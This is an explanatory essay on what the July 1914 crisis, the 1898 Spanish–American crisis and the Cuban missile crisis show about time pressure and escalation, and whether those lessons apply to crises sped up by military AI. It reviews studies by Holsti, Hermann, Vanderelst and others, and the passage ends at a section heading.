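# What historical crises show about time pressure and escalation, and whether it applies to AI-accelerated crises

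## What is time pressure in a crisis, and why look to history for evidence about AI?

An international crisis is a confrontation in which a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, believe they have limited time to respond, and think fighting has become more likely. Examples include the July 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Before about 1960, scholars mostly wrote about the famous crises one at a time. Since then, political scientists have also compared them, partly to find out why some end in war. From early on, they have studied how much time leaders have to decide.

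The question has come back because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, sort intelligence and recommend responses. Many analysts expect this to make crises faster and therefore more dangerous. Their argument has four links:

1. AI speeds up sensing, analysis and military response.
2. Leaders therefore get less time to decide.
3. Less time puts leaders under more stress, cuts short their search for options, or rewards the side that strikes first.
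4. The crisis escalates.

Whether AI takes time away from leaders is an open question about technology. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, worries that human operators will lack the time to check a machine's recommendation, but she also thinks that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time. History can help instead with the much older question of how time pressure affects leaders.

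### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has yet studied an AI-accelerated crisis between major powers in enough detail to test the argument, and there is also limited evidence from crises without AI. Messmer points out that little data on nuclear crises exists. She raises this as a problem for training AI systems, but it is just as much a problem for human researchers. McClelland (1975), in *Crisis and Threat in the International Setting*, repeats the economist Kenneth Boulding's complaint that not enough happened in history. Researchers also can't rerun a crisis such as July 1914 with an extra month to see whether it would have ended differently.

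So researchers rely on the diplomatic documents of 1914 and 1962, a large dataset called International Crisis Behavior, and experiments in which people decide with more or less time. Scholars have long disputed whether such evidence applies to new crises. The French theorist Raymond Aron doubted that crises are alike enough to compare. Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, granted that every situation is new if one counts all of its properties, but replied that people get through daily life only by sorting new situations by a few properties and ignoring the rest. If an analyst picks the right few, what is known about a class of situations applies to the new case. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle which properties matter. If machine speed is one of them, an AI-accelerated crisis may belong to a different class from the crises of 1914 and 1962.

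The first thing to check in this kind of evidence is whether response time varied independently of other features of the crisis, because often it did not. Hermann once planned a simulation of foreign policy-making with twelve kinds of situation, combining two levels of warning, two of response time and three of threat. According to Robinson (1968), in the encyclopedia article *Crisis*, the simulation proved too crude for that many, and Hermann had to compare the most crisis-like situations with the least crisis-like. Threat, surprise and time pressure all change together in that comparison, so it can't show which of them caused a difference in the results. In real crises too, these factors can be hard to separate. An invasion leaves the defender very little time and is also already violent, so short response times and violence will occur together in the records even if time pressure caused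 none of the violence. Statisticians call a third factor like the invasion, which accounts for both, a confounder.

The task used in a study also matters. Robinson warned that most laboratory studies of stress give subjects a fixed list of alternatives and a single best answer. Leaders in a crisis have to find the alternatives and negotiate over them, and he thought these stages probably take more time than the final choice. A study can therefore measure the effect of time pressure accurately, but on a task unlike the one leaders face.

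### Crisis, escalation and stress

Escalation is a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict, up to war or the use of nuclear weapons. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), distinguishes vertical escalation, in which fighting intensifies, from horizontal escalation, in which it spreads to other places or domains. Either kind can begin by accident or by design. Either can also lead to further escalation, because once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal in its own right, even when the original stakes were low. Because the term covers such different conflicts, a finding about border clashes may not apply to nuclear war.

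Crisis stress is the psychological strain a crisis puts on decision-makers. In *State Behavior in International Crisis*, Brecher (1979) modeled how this stress affects the way leaders cope and what they choose. He traced it to their perceptions of a threat to values, time pressure, and the probability of war. Because time pressure is only one of these three sources, evidence that leaders were severely stressed, or that stress made them decide badly, does not by itself show that a shortage of time was the cause.

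Hermann's definition of crisis, the most influential early one, gave time a larger role. It describes a situation that threatens high-priority goals, surprises decision-makers, and "restricts the amount of time available for response before the decision is transformed". The last phrase is useful because it ties the deadline to the point when waiting has changed the choice itself. In June 1950, as the South Korean army collapsed, American officials came to believe that without quick intervention the North would hold the whole peninsula. In October 1962, they believed that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire, any attempt to remove them would risk a launch.

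Hermann cared about time as leaders perceived it. President Truman first met his advisers on Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early on the following Friday. President Kennedy held his first meeting on the missiles on Tuesday 16 October and proclaimed the blockade a week later. The Korean decision was somewhat faster by the calendar, and Hermann cited evidence that participants perceived an even wider gap, though he put both decisions near the short end of the scale.

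He then treated threat, time and awareness as the three dimensions of a cube. Each of the eight corners is an ideal type of situation with its own expected style of decision-making. A crisis is the corner that combines high threat, short time and surprise. He called his claims about the corners hypotheses and left the testing to others.

The definition leaves out three events that most historians would call crises. Hermann placed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the 1958 shelling of Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, outside the crisis corner of the cube because American officials had seen both coming. The Berlin confrontation of 1961 fell further outside, since the Soviet ultimatum allowed six months and Khrushchev had been talking about it for months beforehand.

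Surprise was the easier condition to drop from the definition of a crisis. McClelland argued that truly surprising developments do not lead directly to crises, because governments first have to get used to the changed circumstances. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (1982) note in *Crises in World Politics* that Hermann himself had dropped surprise as a necessary condition by 1980. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses a definition that combines serious threat, time pressure and high uncertainty, without surprise. The older triad still appears in reference works, including the International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Crisis Management* (2014).

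The requirement that decision time be "short" caused more trouble, because nobody could say how short. Robinson objected that a short time for one decision may be a long time for another. The International Crisis Behavior project required only time pressure within a finite period, and the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing defined crisis by the perceived danger of war, leaving time out. Loosening the requirement also helps researchers. If every crisis is short by definition, a collection of crises contains no long ones, and a researcher cannot use it to test whether short crises turn out worse. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, took a more useful approach by letting perceived urgency and surprise vary across 81 cases of threats that cross borders. They found that both helped shape how policymakers decided.

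### Available, needed and response time

Much of the confusion about fast crises comes from using one word, "time", for different quantities. Available time is the time between learning of an event and the last moment at which a response can still matter. Needed time is what leaders require to verify the information, weigh their options and consult. Time pressure depends on the relation between them:

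time pressure = needed time ÷ available time

Pressure becomes serious as this ratio approaches 1, and above 1 leaders have to skip something. Suppose a president has thirty minutes to respond to a warning. If checking it and consulting advisers takes five minutes, the ratio is about 0.17 and the president has time to reconsider. If the same steps take forty minutes and the deadline is unchanged, the ratio is 1.33 and the president must act on unchecked information or lose the chance to act.

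Robinson made the same point when he argued that the time needed for a decision depends on who is deciding, how many people take part and how complex the task is. His example was Britain's attempt to join the Common Market between 1960 and 1963. The Foreign Office had nearly three years, but its schedule was still crowded because it had so much to work out. AI can therefore increase or reduce time pressure, since faster weapons can shrink the time available while faster analysis can shrink the time needed.

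Response time is the time a state actually took between perceiving the trigger, the event that set off the crisis, and making its major response. Historians can often date both ends, so it is the easiest of the quantities to record. It can mislead as a stand-in for the others, though, because a fast response need not mean that time was short. A tenant who has thirty days to answer a lease offer may sign within an hour because she had already decided to accept. Her response time is under an hour, but her available time is thirty days and she is under no time pressure.

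Governments prepare decisions in advance too. When the shelling of Quemoy began on 23 August 1958, the United States quickly reinforced its Seventh Fleet nearby. The journalist Stewart Alsop wrote that Washington had made the basic decisions in 1954 and 1955. Hermann thought this was overstated but essentially right. In his view, time was still short, but officials needed less of it because they had done the thinking beforehand. He expected such prepared decisions to come faster than decisions in a true crisis. If he was right, some of the quickest responses on record came from governments under comparatively little pressure, and it would be a mistake to treat every quick response as a hurried one.

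Slow responses are no easier to interpret. A government that takes a week to respond may have had a month, or it may have missed its chance. The United States missed its chance during the Hungarian uprising of November 1956, when American officials were absorbed by the Suez crisis and made no decision until Soviet troops had already changed the situation. Response time also doesn't show how long a crisis lasted. *Système et crise en politique internationale* (Brecher, 1984) dates the Soviet blockade of Berlin to 24 June 1948 and Truman's order to step up the airlift to 26 June, but the crisis lasted until 12 May 1949.

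### Three routes from short time to escalation

If leaders really do have less time than they need, the shortage could make a crisis escalate in at least three ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most familiar effect of time pressure is worse thinking. Hermann expected leaders short of time to bypass the usual bureaucratic procedures and decide with little fresh intelligence. They would rely instead on loose analogies to earlier crises and their existing beliefs about the other side's hostility. Leaders short of time also consider fewer options. Robinson cites a study of the Korean decision in which American officials had few alternatives and quickly narrowed them to one. He contrasts this with the Marshall Plan for European recovery, which took fifteen weeks and left more room to search for alternatives. The contrast is suggestive, but an invasion and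 an economic collapse differ in more ways than the time they allow for a decision.

Thinking badly in a crisis does not necessarily lead to escalation. Hermann predicted that crisis decisions would tend towards under-reaction as well as over-reaction. McClelland also saw both dangers, and illustrated over-reaction with the physicians of the dying Charles II of England, who bled, purged and blistered the king and finally forced a mixture of antidotes down his throat. Worse thinking can explain escalation only if hurried mistakes tend towards force, and that needs separate evidence.

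Even leaders who reason well can have an incentive to move first. A government may come to believe that it has a brief chance to subdue an opponent, or that time is running out for its side. McClelland observed that such arguments are hard to defeat in the moment, because both the arguments and the replies to them rest on forecasts. Pre-emption is the narrowest case, in which a state attacks because it believes that the enemy is about to. If striking second would be far worse than striking first, a calm and well-informed leader might choose to strike first, and another day of deliberation might only confirm the choice. Such beliefs are likely to take hold in a crisis. Writing about Soviet–American relations in the late 1980s, Hermann suggested that concern about crises was growing because war between the superpowers seemed far more likely to result from a crisis than from a sudden surprise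 attack.

A crisis may also leave too little time for states to send and understand messages. HCSS describes escalation as a spiral of moves and countermoves. Hermann reports a model by the political scientists Ole Holsti, Richard Brody and Robert North that breaks each exchange into four steps. One state acts, the other perceives the act, the other replies, and the first state perceives the reply. Perceiving takes time because officials have to receive the message, assess it and argue about what it meant. If the first state makes its next move before its officials have finished, it is acting on an outdated picture of its opponent, and a conciliatory offer may arrive after the orders it was meant to prevent.

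Early crisis research supports this route less than the other two. Robinson does little more than say that communication theory, which covers overloaded networks and distorted messages, bears on crisis. The route still differs from worse thinking, because each government could have enough time for its own decision while the exchange between them fails. Extra hours in one capital would help the people there think, but would help the exchange much less if the other side kept acting.

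## What did the studies of July 1914 find about time and stress?

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and on 23 July sent it an ultimatum, giving it forty-eight hours to answer. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, calling up its reservists and moving its whole army to war stations. Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and declared war on it on 1 August. The next evening Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let German troops through to France. By the night of 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain.

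Most of the important decisions fell in the last twelve days of the crisis, which is why people who worry about fast crises often cite 1914. But Austria-Hungary had taken twenty-five days to produce its ultimatum, and it deliberately left Serbia short of time by giving it only two days to answer. For much of July, leaders elsewhere had time but didn't feel they needed it. A senior British diplomat expected the crisis to pass. As late as 28 July, the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, thought there was no longer any reason for war.

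### How Holsti turned telegrams into numbers

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, tried to measure how leaders' sense of time and of their own choices changed as the crisis worsened. He belonged to a Stanford University group, led by Robert North, that used 1914 as a test case. The group used content analysis, in which coders mark each statement in a document that fits one of a fixed set of categories, then count the results. For instance, if an official wrote that his country must act before the enemy does, a coder would mark the statement as a perception of time.

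The study used the diplomatic records of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, in editions published between the wars. It did not include records from Serbia or Belgium, although they received two of the three ultimatums described above. It therefore measures how time looked to the leaders of the great powers, some of whom were setting the deadlines.

Coding involves judgement, so Holsti reported how well different coders agreed, which was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of work, though coders can agree and still misread what a diplomat meant. To follow change over time, the Stanford researchers divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation, so the early periods are long and the last ones short.

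Stress was harder to measure. With no physiological data on the leaders, the group inferred it from the emotional charge of their statements, including the hostility they perceived. For his main statistical test, Holsti compared an earlier period, 27 June to 28 July, with a later and more stressful one, 29 July to 4 August.

This leaves a risk of circularity, because the same telegrams are used to measure both stress and its supposed effects. Holsti (1972), in *Crisis, escalation, war*, partly addressed this by comparing the hostility in the documents with stock and bond prices, gold flows, wheat futures, exchange rates and interest rates from the same period. Investors had their own reasons to judge the danger correctly, so their behavior provides an outside check on whether the documents reflect real alarm, though not on whether a lack of time caused it.

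### Time and the near future

The first hypothesis was that, as stress rises, leaders will treat time as increasingly important to their decisions and worry more about the immediate future than the distant one.

To test the first part, Holsti ranked the twelve periods by the adjusted frequency with which leaders treated time as important. He then used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether late periods tended to rank above early ones. The test statistic, U, counts the pairs in which an early period outranks a late one, so it is zero if every late period outranks every early one. If seven periods were early and five late, there would be 792 ways to split the twelve, so a perfect separation would occur by chance about once in 792 tries.

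The hypothesis held for 1914, according to the master's thesis *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making* (Vanderelst, 1969). Leaders talked more about time as the crisis reached its end. The thesis later applied the method to another war.

What this proves is less clear. The dividing line falls on the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, so the test compares weeks of peace with a week in which one war had started and armies were mobilising for a larger one. Mentions of time rose between the two, but so did the threat and the number of soldiers on the move. Anything that rose steadily through late July would pass the same test. The odds above also assume that the periods are independent, but each grew out of the one before.

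Holsti also thought that time pressure and stress affect each other. According to Vanderelst, he held that ultimatums and other threats with deadlines raise the stress on whoever receives them, and that stress distorts people's sense of time. If that's right, a leader who says there is no time left may be describing a real deadline or his own state of mind, and a count of such statements mixes the two.

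Holsti points out that no state in 1914 could land a sudden blow that would cripple an enemy's power to hit back. But during the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies had both the ability and the intent to do so. He drew a lesson from this for the nuclear strategists who hoped that weapons able to survive an attack would let leaders wait before responding. He thought that being able to wait may be necessary but isn't enough, because leaders must also believe that waiting will serve them better than acting, and that the other side believes the same.

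An episode in his notes shows how such fears could grow. When the Tsar approved the mobilisation of several Russian military districts and the Black Sea fleet on 25 July, he added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet was no match for the German one, but the Kaiser worked out that its torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours, and he ordered his own fleet home. The threat he was responding to owed a lot to the Tsar's careless addition.

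### Whose hands were tied?

Holsti next hypothesized that leaders in a crisis would see fewer options for themselves than for their enemies, and that as stress increased, their own options would seem to shrink and their enemies' to grow. He also looked at how leaders saw their allies.

The documents contain many examples of leaders who believed the other side could ease the crisis. When Russia began to mobilise, the Kaiser wrote that he must mobilise too, and that the Tsar had taken the responsibility on himself. He told the Tsar that Russia could still avert disaster. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, believed that mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button". The Kaiser believed that Britain could calm things at once by telling France and Russia that it wouldn't help them. Leaders were more sympathetic towards their allies. One British document describes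 France as not wanting war but being obliged to join because of its alliance.

Vanderelst explains this pattern with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's own actions. A leader who knows that war will be ruinous, but is pursuing a policy likely to cause it, can ease the discomfort by deciding that he has no choice and the enemy does. This seems plausible, but it is hard to confirm from what leaders wrote, because a leader who wants war has just as much reason to write that the other side forced it on him.

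Holsti granted that leaders might have had political or strategic reasons for such statements, especially in documents meant for wide circulation. So he looked separately at the most private papers, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes and British Foreign Office minutes, and found that they didn't differ materially from the rest. This is evidence that the pattern wasn't all propaganda, but it can't rule out excuses that leaders made to their colleagues or to themselves.

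### The flow of messages

Holsti's third subject was communication overload. He drew on James G. Miller's research on people who receive more information than they can process. He also compared one of his hypotheses to an earlier prediction by the political scientist Harold Lasswell that writing grows terse once people recognise a crisis as serious.

The overload hypothesis was hard to test because overload depends on how many messages a foreign office can handle. Holsti discussed how to determine that limit but did not resolve the question. A rise in the number of telegrams suggests overload, but a ministry that works through the night can also read more of them. The evidence on messages is therefore weaker than the evidence on time and alternatives.

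The individual cases he collected are more revealing, partly because in several of them the trouble had little to do with the volume of messages. On 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, undercut him with a telegram telling the Austrians to mobilise against Russia at once. Vienna could read both messages, but the advice in them was contradictory.

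In St Petersburg, Foreign Minister Sergei Sazonov helped browbeat the Tsar into ordering general mobilisation. He then telephoned the chief of staff, told him he could now smash his telephone, and advised him to disappear for the rest of the day. In Vienna, Chief of Staff Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf ordered mobilisation a day early in case the Emperor had second thoughts.

These men had little time to reconsider because they, or the people around them, had arranged it that way. Sazonov seems to have used haste to protect a decision already made. Researchers will miss this if they count the hours available in late July without asking who set the limit.

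### Hostility and military strength

The Stanford group also asked whether leaders chose war after comparing their armies with their enemies' and judging the odds good. Dina Zinnes, Robert North and Howard Koch tested this in 1961 by counting statements about capability and statements about threat. Holsti and Brody (2021), in a Spanish-language account of the Stanford work, report that perceptions of capability grew rarer as perceptions of threat grew more frequent.

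The same study found that German leaders knew their country could not win a war on two fronts. In Vanderelst's retelling, Germany and Austria-Hungary had strongly wanted before the crisis to avoid war until their military position improved, but they gave up that aim as emotion rose.

The leaders knew the odds were poor, stopped discussing them and went ahead. This seems to be the best evidence from 1914 that stress made leaders think worse, but it also fits the logic of preventive war. Conrad said that Austria-Hungary could have fought with its cards on the table in 1908–09, that it still had the better chances in 1912–13, and that war had now become a gamble. Someone who reasons like this can calmly accept bad odds if he expects worse ones next year. His deadline is years away, so a few extra days in July would not have relieved the pressure.

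Hostility can also feed on itself with no deadline at all. McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, built a model of the messages that six countries exchanged in the 38 days before the war. It is a Markov model, meaning that the next step depends on the current state and ignores the longer history. In their central assumption, the hostility a leader perceives now depends only on

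P(now) = f(P(just before), M)

where P is the intensity of perceived hostility and M is the intensity of the hostile messages most recently received. Nothing in that assumption refers to the time remaining. If each side answers hostility with enough hostility of its own, the exchange can get steadily worse whether the messages arrive a day apart or a month apart. The model was a proposal for explaining the record, and other explanations may fit it too, but it shows that an escalating spiral is no proof of time pressure.

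Part of the hostility came from how each side reported the other's statements. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) reviewed studies that compared British and German statements with later reports or paraphrases of them. People exaggerated the power imagery in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's, which increased the sense of threat. More time might have let officials check the originals, or it might have produced more distorted reports.

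### The same method applied to 1898

One way to test whether leaders talk about time because they are short of it is to look at a slower crisis. Vanderelst did roughly this with the sixteen weeks before the Spanish–American War of 1898. Spain was fighting a rebellion in Cuba when the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February. An official inquiry followed, and in April President McKinley advised Congress to intervene by force. He had no major mobilisation timetable to worry about, and no enemy army was about to cross his border.

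Vanderelst coded 269 units of text by leading American officials and found 201 perceptions of time. There were 14 in the first fortnight of the year, 50 in the fortnight from 12 March and 56 in the next. The officials' focus moved towards the near future, which matched Holsti's second prediction. The distant future was the subject of 10 of the 14 perceptions in the first fortnight, compared with 3 of 23 in the last.

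American leaders became preoccupied with time during a crisis that lasted months. They worried most about politics at home. The largest group of their time perceptions, 37 per cent, concerned the American situation, including an impatient Congress, and only 23 per cent concerned Cuba. The thesis argues that Spain had conceded so much by 10 April that patience could have secured Cuba's independence without a war, but that probably no one could have restrained American opinion. If officials can feel this hurried in a slow crisis, rising talk of time in 1914 is weak evidence that the speed of events was to blame.

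These counts are raw totals, so if officials wrote more in late March, the number of references to time would rise even if each document contained no more of them. Holsti's adjusted frequencies were meant to avoid this. The number also fell by more than half in the final fortnight before the war. Vanderelst attributes the drop to Congress having taken over the problem by then. If so, the officials he studied were no longer the ones making the decisions.

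His results on alternatives were mixed. He sorted 296 statements by whether the writer saw several options, saw only one, ruled an option out, or saw events moving beyond the actor's control.

| Whose options | Several open | Only one | Ruled out | Beyond control | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 22 | 92 | 67 | 24 | 205 |
| Spain | 18 | 34 | 33 | 6 | 91 |

American officials described real choice in about 11 per cent of their statements about their own country and about 20 per cent of those about Spain. This fits Holsti's prediction that the enemy would seem freer, but the gap is modest, and officials mostly thought Spain lacked real choice too. Late in the crisis, they made more statements about America's restricted choices. Contrary to prediction, they did not come to see Spain's options as expanding.

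Vanderelst recorded no statements about alternatives in the fortnight of the *Maine* explosion. He reports that McKinley and his advisers had decided to withhold their opinions until the inquiry was finished. A sudden shock doesn't have to produce a hurried decision if a government has a procedure for waiting, though waiting didn't prevent the war in this case.

### Can one war show that short time causes war?

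The Stanford studies provide decent evidence that leaders in 1914 felt short of time, and increasingly so as war approached. It is much harder to show that this feeling helped cause the war, because leaders near a war will talk about time whether haste is driving them into it or they have already chosen war and want to fight it well.

It also doesn't follow that stress damaged their judgement. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, describes a general finding that stress improves performance up to a point and impairs it beyond that. The turning point varies between people and tasks, and nobody knows where it lay for Bethmann or Sazonov. He adds that acute stress is only one reason a government's decision-making may break down. Struggles between officials are another, and the conflicting telegrams from Berlin look at least as much like a result of those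 struggles as of stress.

The published record has gaps that no coding scheme can fill. Much of what mattered in late July happened in conversation, and it appears in the telegrams only if someone wrote it down. Governments also chose which documents to publish, at a time when blame for the war was politically contested.

The biggest weakness of these studies is that all their data come from one crisis, which ended in war. The Balkan crises of 1912–13 offer a partial comparison. The great powers had similar alliances then, and their armies already depended on railways, but they didn't fight each other. Railways and alliances alone therefore can't explain why they went to war in 1914.

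Holsti knew he had only one case, and he planned further studies, including one of the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that if only one crisis in ten turned out like 1914, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but the result should give little comfort in the nuclear age. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't add support for the causal claim.

### Did the timetables force the pace?

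Historians have written so much about the origins of the war that, according to Bell in *Origins of the War of 1914*, a reader who knew the main European languages could spend a lifetime on the subject without getting near the end. The dispute that matters here is whether the military plans of 1914 left leaders no choice about going to war.

*War by Timetable* (1969), by A. J. P. Taylor, is the best-known version of the argument that railway timetables caused the First World War. Mobilisation meant moving millions of men by rail on schedules that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its war plan, associated with the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to beat France quickly while Russia was still assembling its army. Once Russia began to mobilise, every day that Germany waited left it less time to do this. And since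 the German plan began with an advance through Belgium, German mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion.

The generals talked as if they had no choice. Russian officers resisted mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. One of them said once the moment was chosen there was no going back. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to attack only in the east, and Moltke told him it was impossible because an army of a million men could not be improvised.

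Other scholars ask why the plans were so rigid. Van Evera's *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914* (2011, first printed in 1985) traces the war to six misperceptions common in Europe, including an exaggerated belief in the power of the offensive. That belief strengthened the arguments for pre-emptive and preventive war. If defenders had the advantage, as they seemed to once trench warfare began, governments could have waited more safely. Jack Snyder's *Perceptions of the Security Dilemma in 1914* (1985) likewise stresses the general staffs' offensive plans. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Offensive plans make it much worse because preparations to defend look the same as preparations to attack.

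On this reading, time pressure helped cause the war, but mainly because whoever moved first gained an advantage. A longer ultimatum would not have removed the pressure to move first. If Germany had given Russia a week to reply instead of twelve hours, and Russia had kept mobilising, German generals would have been more frightened by the end of the week. Leaders needed a way to stop the armies while the diplomats talked.

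The opposing view holds that leaders knew what they were doing. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that statesmen understood very well that general mobilisation would probably mean war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had come to think war unavoidable. In his account, the haste followed from that political judgement. Herwig's *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* compares the main theories with the evidence from each capital and similarly concludes that small groups of men made deliberate decisions for reasons of power politics. The sociologist Theodore Abel had gone further in 1941, claiming that leaders always decide on war after careful calculation, between one and five years before the fighting starts. Holsti cited him as a direct challenge to his own hypotheses.

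If this side is right, more time would have helped only if it had changed what leaders wanted or believed. The deadlines would then have been mostly a result of decisions to fight, and governments would have used them to fix the blame or keep the military advantage. Abel's version seems too strong for 1914. Both the Tsar and the Kaiser drew back from war during the crisis before the people around them persuaded them otherwise, which is hard to explain if they were carrying out a settled plan. But this doesn't show that a lack of time overcame them, since they had long enough to hesitate.

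How much time pressure explains also depends on how many governments one holds responsible for the war. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014) describes the gradual erosion of the old view that Germany bore full responsibility. If Germany had simply planned the war, its enemies' lack of time would explain little about why it broke out. The time governments had to react to one another in the last days matters more if several of them contributed.

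Jack Levy's own account, *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), falls between the two camps. German leaders were willing to risk a continental war in support of Austria-Hungary, but they hoped that Britain would stay out. On 29 July Grey warned that if Britain had to intervene, the decision would have to be very rapid. The next day Bethmann was pressing Vienna to accept mediation. By then Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and Russia ordered general mobilisation that day. More time might have mattered here, because Grey's warning had made the German government want to draw back, and it had only a day or two to persuade an ally that had spent most of July preparing to fight.

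## What does the Cuban missile crisis show about having more time?

The Cuban missile crisis looks like the opposite of July 1914, because President Kennedy and his advisers had most of a week to think before they acted, and the crisis ended without a war. The extra time probably led Kennedy to a safer first move. It is harder to credit it for the settlement, which the two governments reached at the end of a second, far more hurried week.

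### How much time did Kennedy have?

On Sunday 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. Kennedy learned of them two days later. According to George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. Kennedy was lucky to have that long. In September his administration had decided to keep its spy planes away from western Cuba, and if it had reversed that decision two weeks later than it did, he might have learned of the missiles only once they were ready.

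Kennedy chose to use the time he had to consult about fifteen advisers, who met in secret as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). At first almost all of them favoured an air strike, and so did Kennedy on the Tuesday and Wednesday. For a moment on Tuesday, the only alternative seemed to be leaving the missiles in place. On Wednesday the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, developed the idea of a naval blockade, which had come up briefly the day before. Support for the air strike then shrank over several days. On Monday 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally required a declaration of war.

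Keeping the discovery secret protected those first days. Kennedy thought that a diplomatic protest without action could make the Soviets rush to exploit the missiles, which would have left him less time.

The blockade gave both sides more time. George credits it with letting Kennedy postpone the risk of a major war and keep personal control of what American forces did. But it couldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba, and supporters of the air strike didn't see how it would put enough pressure on Khrushchev before the missiles were ready. Kennedy was betting that Khrushchev would back down "if given sufficient time and shown determination", as his brother Robert Kennedy later put it.

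Meanwhile, American preparations created a new deadline. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) describes how the United States moved troops and equipment to its south-east during the week of 22 October, so that bombing could begin a week later and an invasion a week after that. If Khrushchev had not given way by then, the invasion would go ahead by default.

Khrushchev's first response to the blockade, on 24 October, was defiant. The next day, according to Langner and Winter's *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, he told the Soviet leadership that he would turn back four ships carrying missiles and offer to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. That offer reached Kennedy on Friday evening, 26 October. On Saturday morning Radio Moscow broadcast a version that also required the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey.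 The same day Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Kennedy gave Khrushchev an ultimatum. Smith quotes Anatoly Gribkov, the Soviet army's chief of operations, who remembered counting minutes rather than days or hours. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to take the American missiles out of Turkey.

The ten-day estimate was probably too generous. Glaeser, following the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that the first missiles were combat-ready by the time the U-2 photographed them, and that crews could have fitted the nearby warheads within days. ExComm had also assumed that Khrushchev would be much harder to move once the missiles were ready, yet he gave them up after they had become operational. So Kennedy had a different amount of time than he thought, and only his beliefs about it could affect how he behaved.

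The missiles would also have left less time in any later crisis. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, thought they would cut the warning of an attack on American bombers in the south-east from fifteen minutes to two or three.

### Kennedy's own verdict

In an interview broadcast on 17 December 1962, Kennedy said of that first week that if he had had to decide within a day of seeing the evidence, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did" (transcript in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). George quotes the remark without "probably", which makes Kennedy sound surer than he was.

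His account is believable partly because he was admitting that his first instinct had been worse than his final choice. His aide Theodore Sorensen also remembered that an air strike appealed to nearly everyone at first. Later evidence suggests an air strike would have been more dangerous than anyone in the room knew. Glaeser puts the Soviet force in Cuba at 40,000 men, while the CIA assumed there were at most a couple of thousand. The Soviet force also had roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, which the Americans knew almost nothing about.

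Still, Kennedy was a politician describing his biggest success less than two months after it happened. Time's *From the Rocking Chair* called the questions kindly and reported that the networks cut the interview from 95 minutes to an hour. Sorensen's memory isn't independent support. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how pro-Kennedy insiders dominated the early writing on the crisis. Their account of brilliant crisis management later gave way to one of miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

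Even if Kennedy was right, it isn't clear how the extra days helped. The advisers didn't discover the tactical weapons or the size of the Soviet force in that time. They did learn that an air strike might not destroy every missile, but they learned this quickly. The way Kennedy ran the meetings may have mattered as much as the number of meetings. He kept his opinions to himself and pressed the group for other options. If he had announced a preference on the first morning, he might have spent the week hearing arguments for it.

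When Kennedy showed the evidence to members of Congress on the Monday, several of them suggested a different course. He thought five days of discussion would have changed their minds. He may have been right, but besides having had less time to discuss the evidence than ExComm, they were not responsible for the outcome. The debate also did not persuade Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who argued for the air strike in ExComm. In 1969 he still thought a strike had been the only effective way to remove the missiles.

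The same interview contains a good counterexample to the idea that more time leads to better decisions. Kennedy said that his advisers had been unanimous and wrong before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961. He had been president for nearly three months by then, far longer than he had to decide what to do in October 1962. He also complained that it had taken many weeks to answer a Soviet note after his 1961 summit with Khrushchev, and said that without a push from the president "you can wait while the world collapses".

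*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) offers another explanation for the advisers' choices. It traces the reasoning of key ExComm members and concludes that their choices depended on whether the Soviets could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons. Time still mattered, because the missiles became more usable with each day of work on them. But since the threat grew as the deadline approached, the advisers may have been responding to the threat rather than to the deadline.

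### Did the two sides understand each other better?
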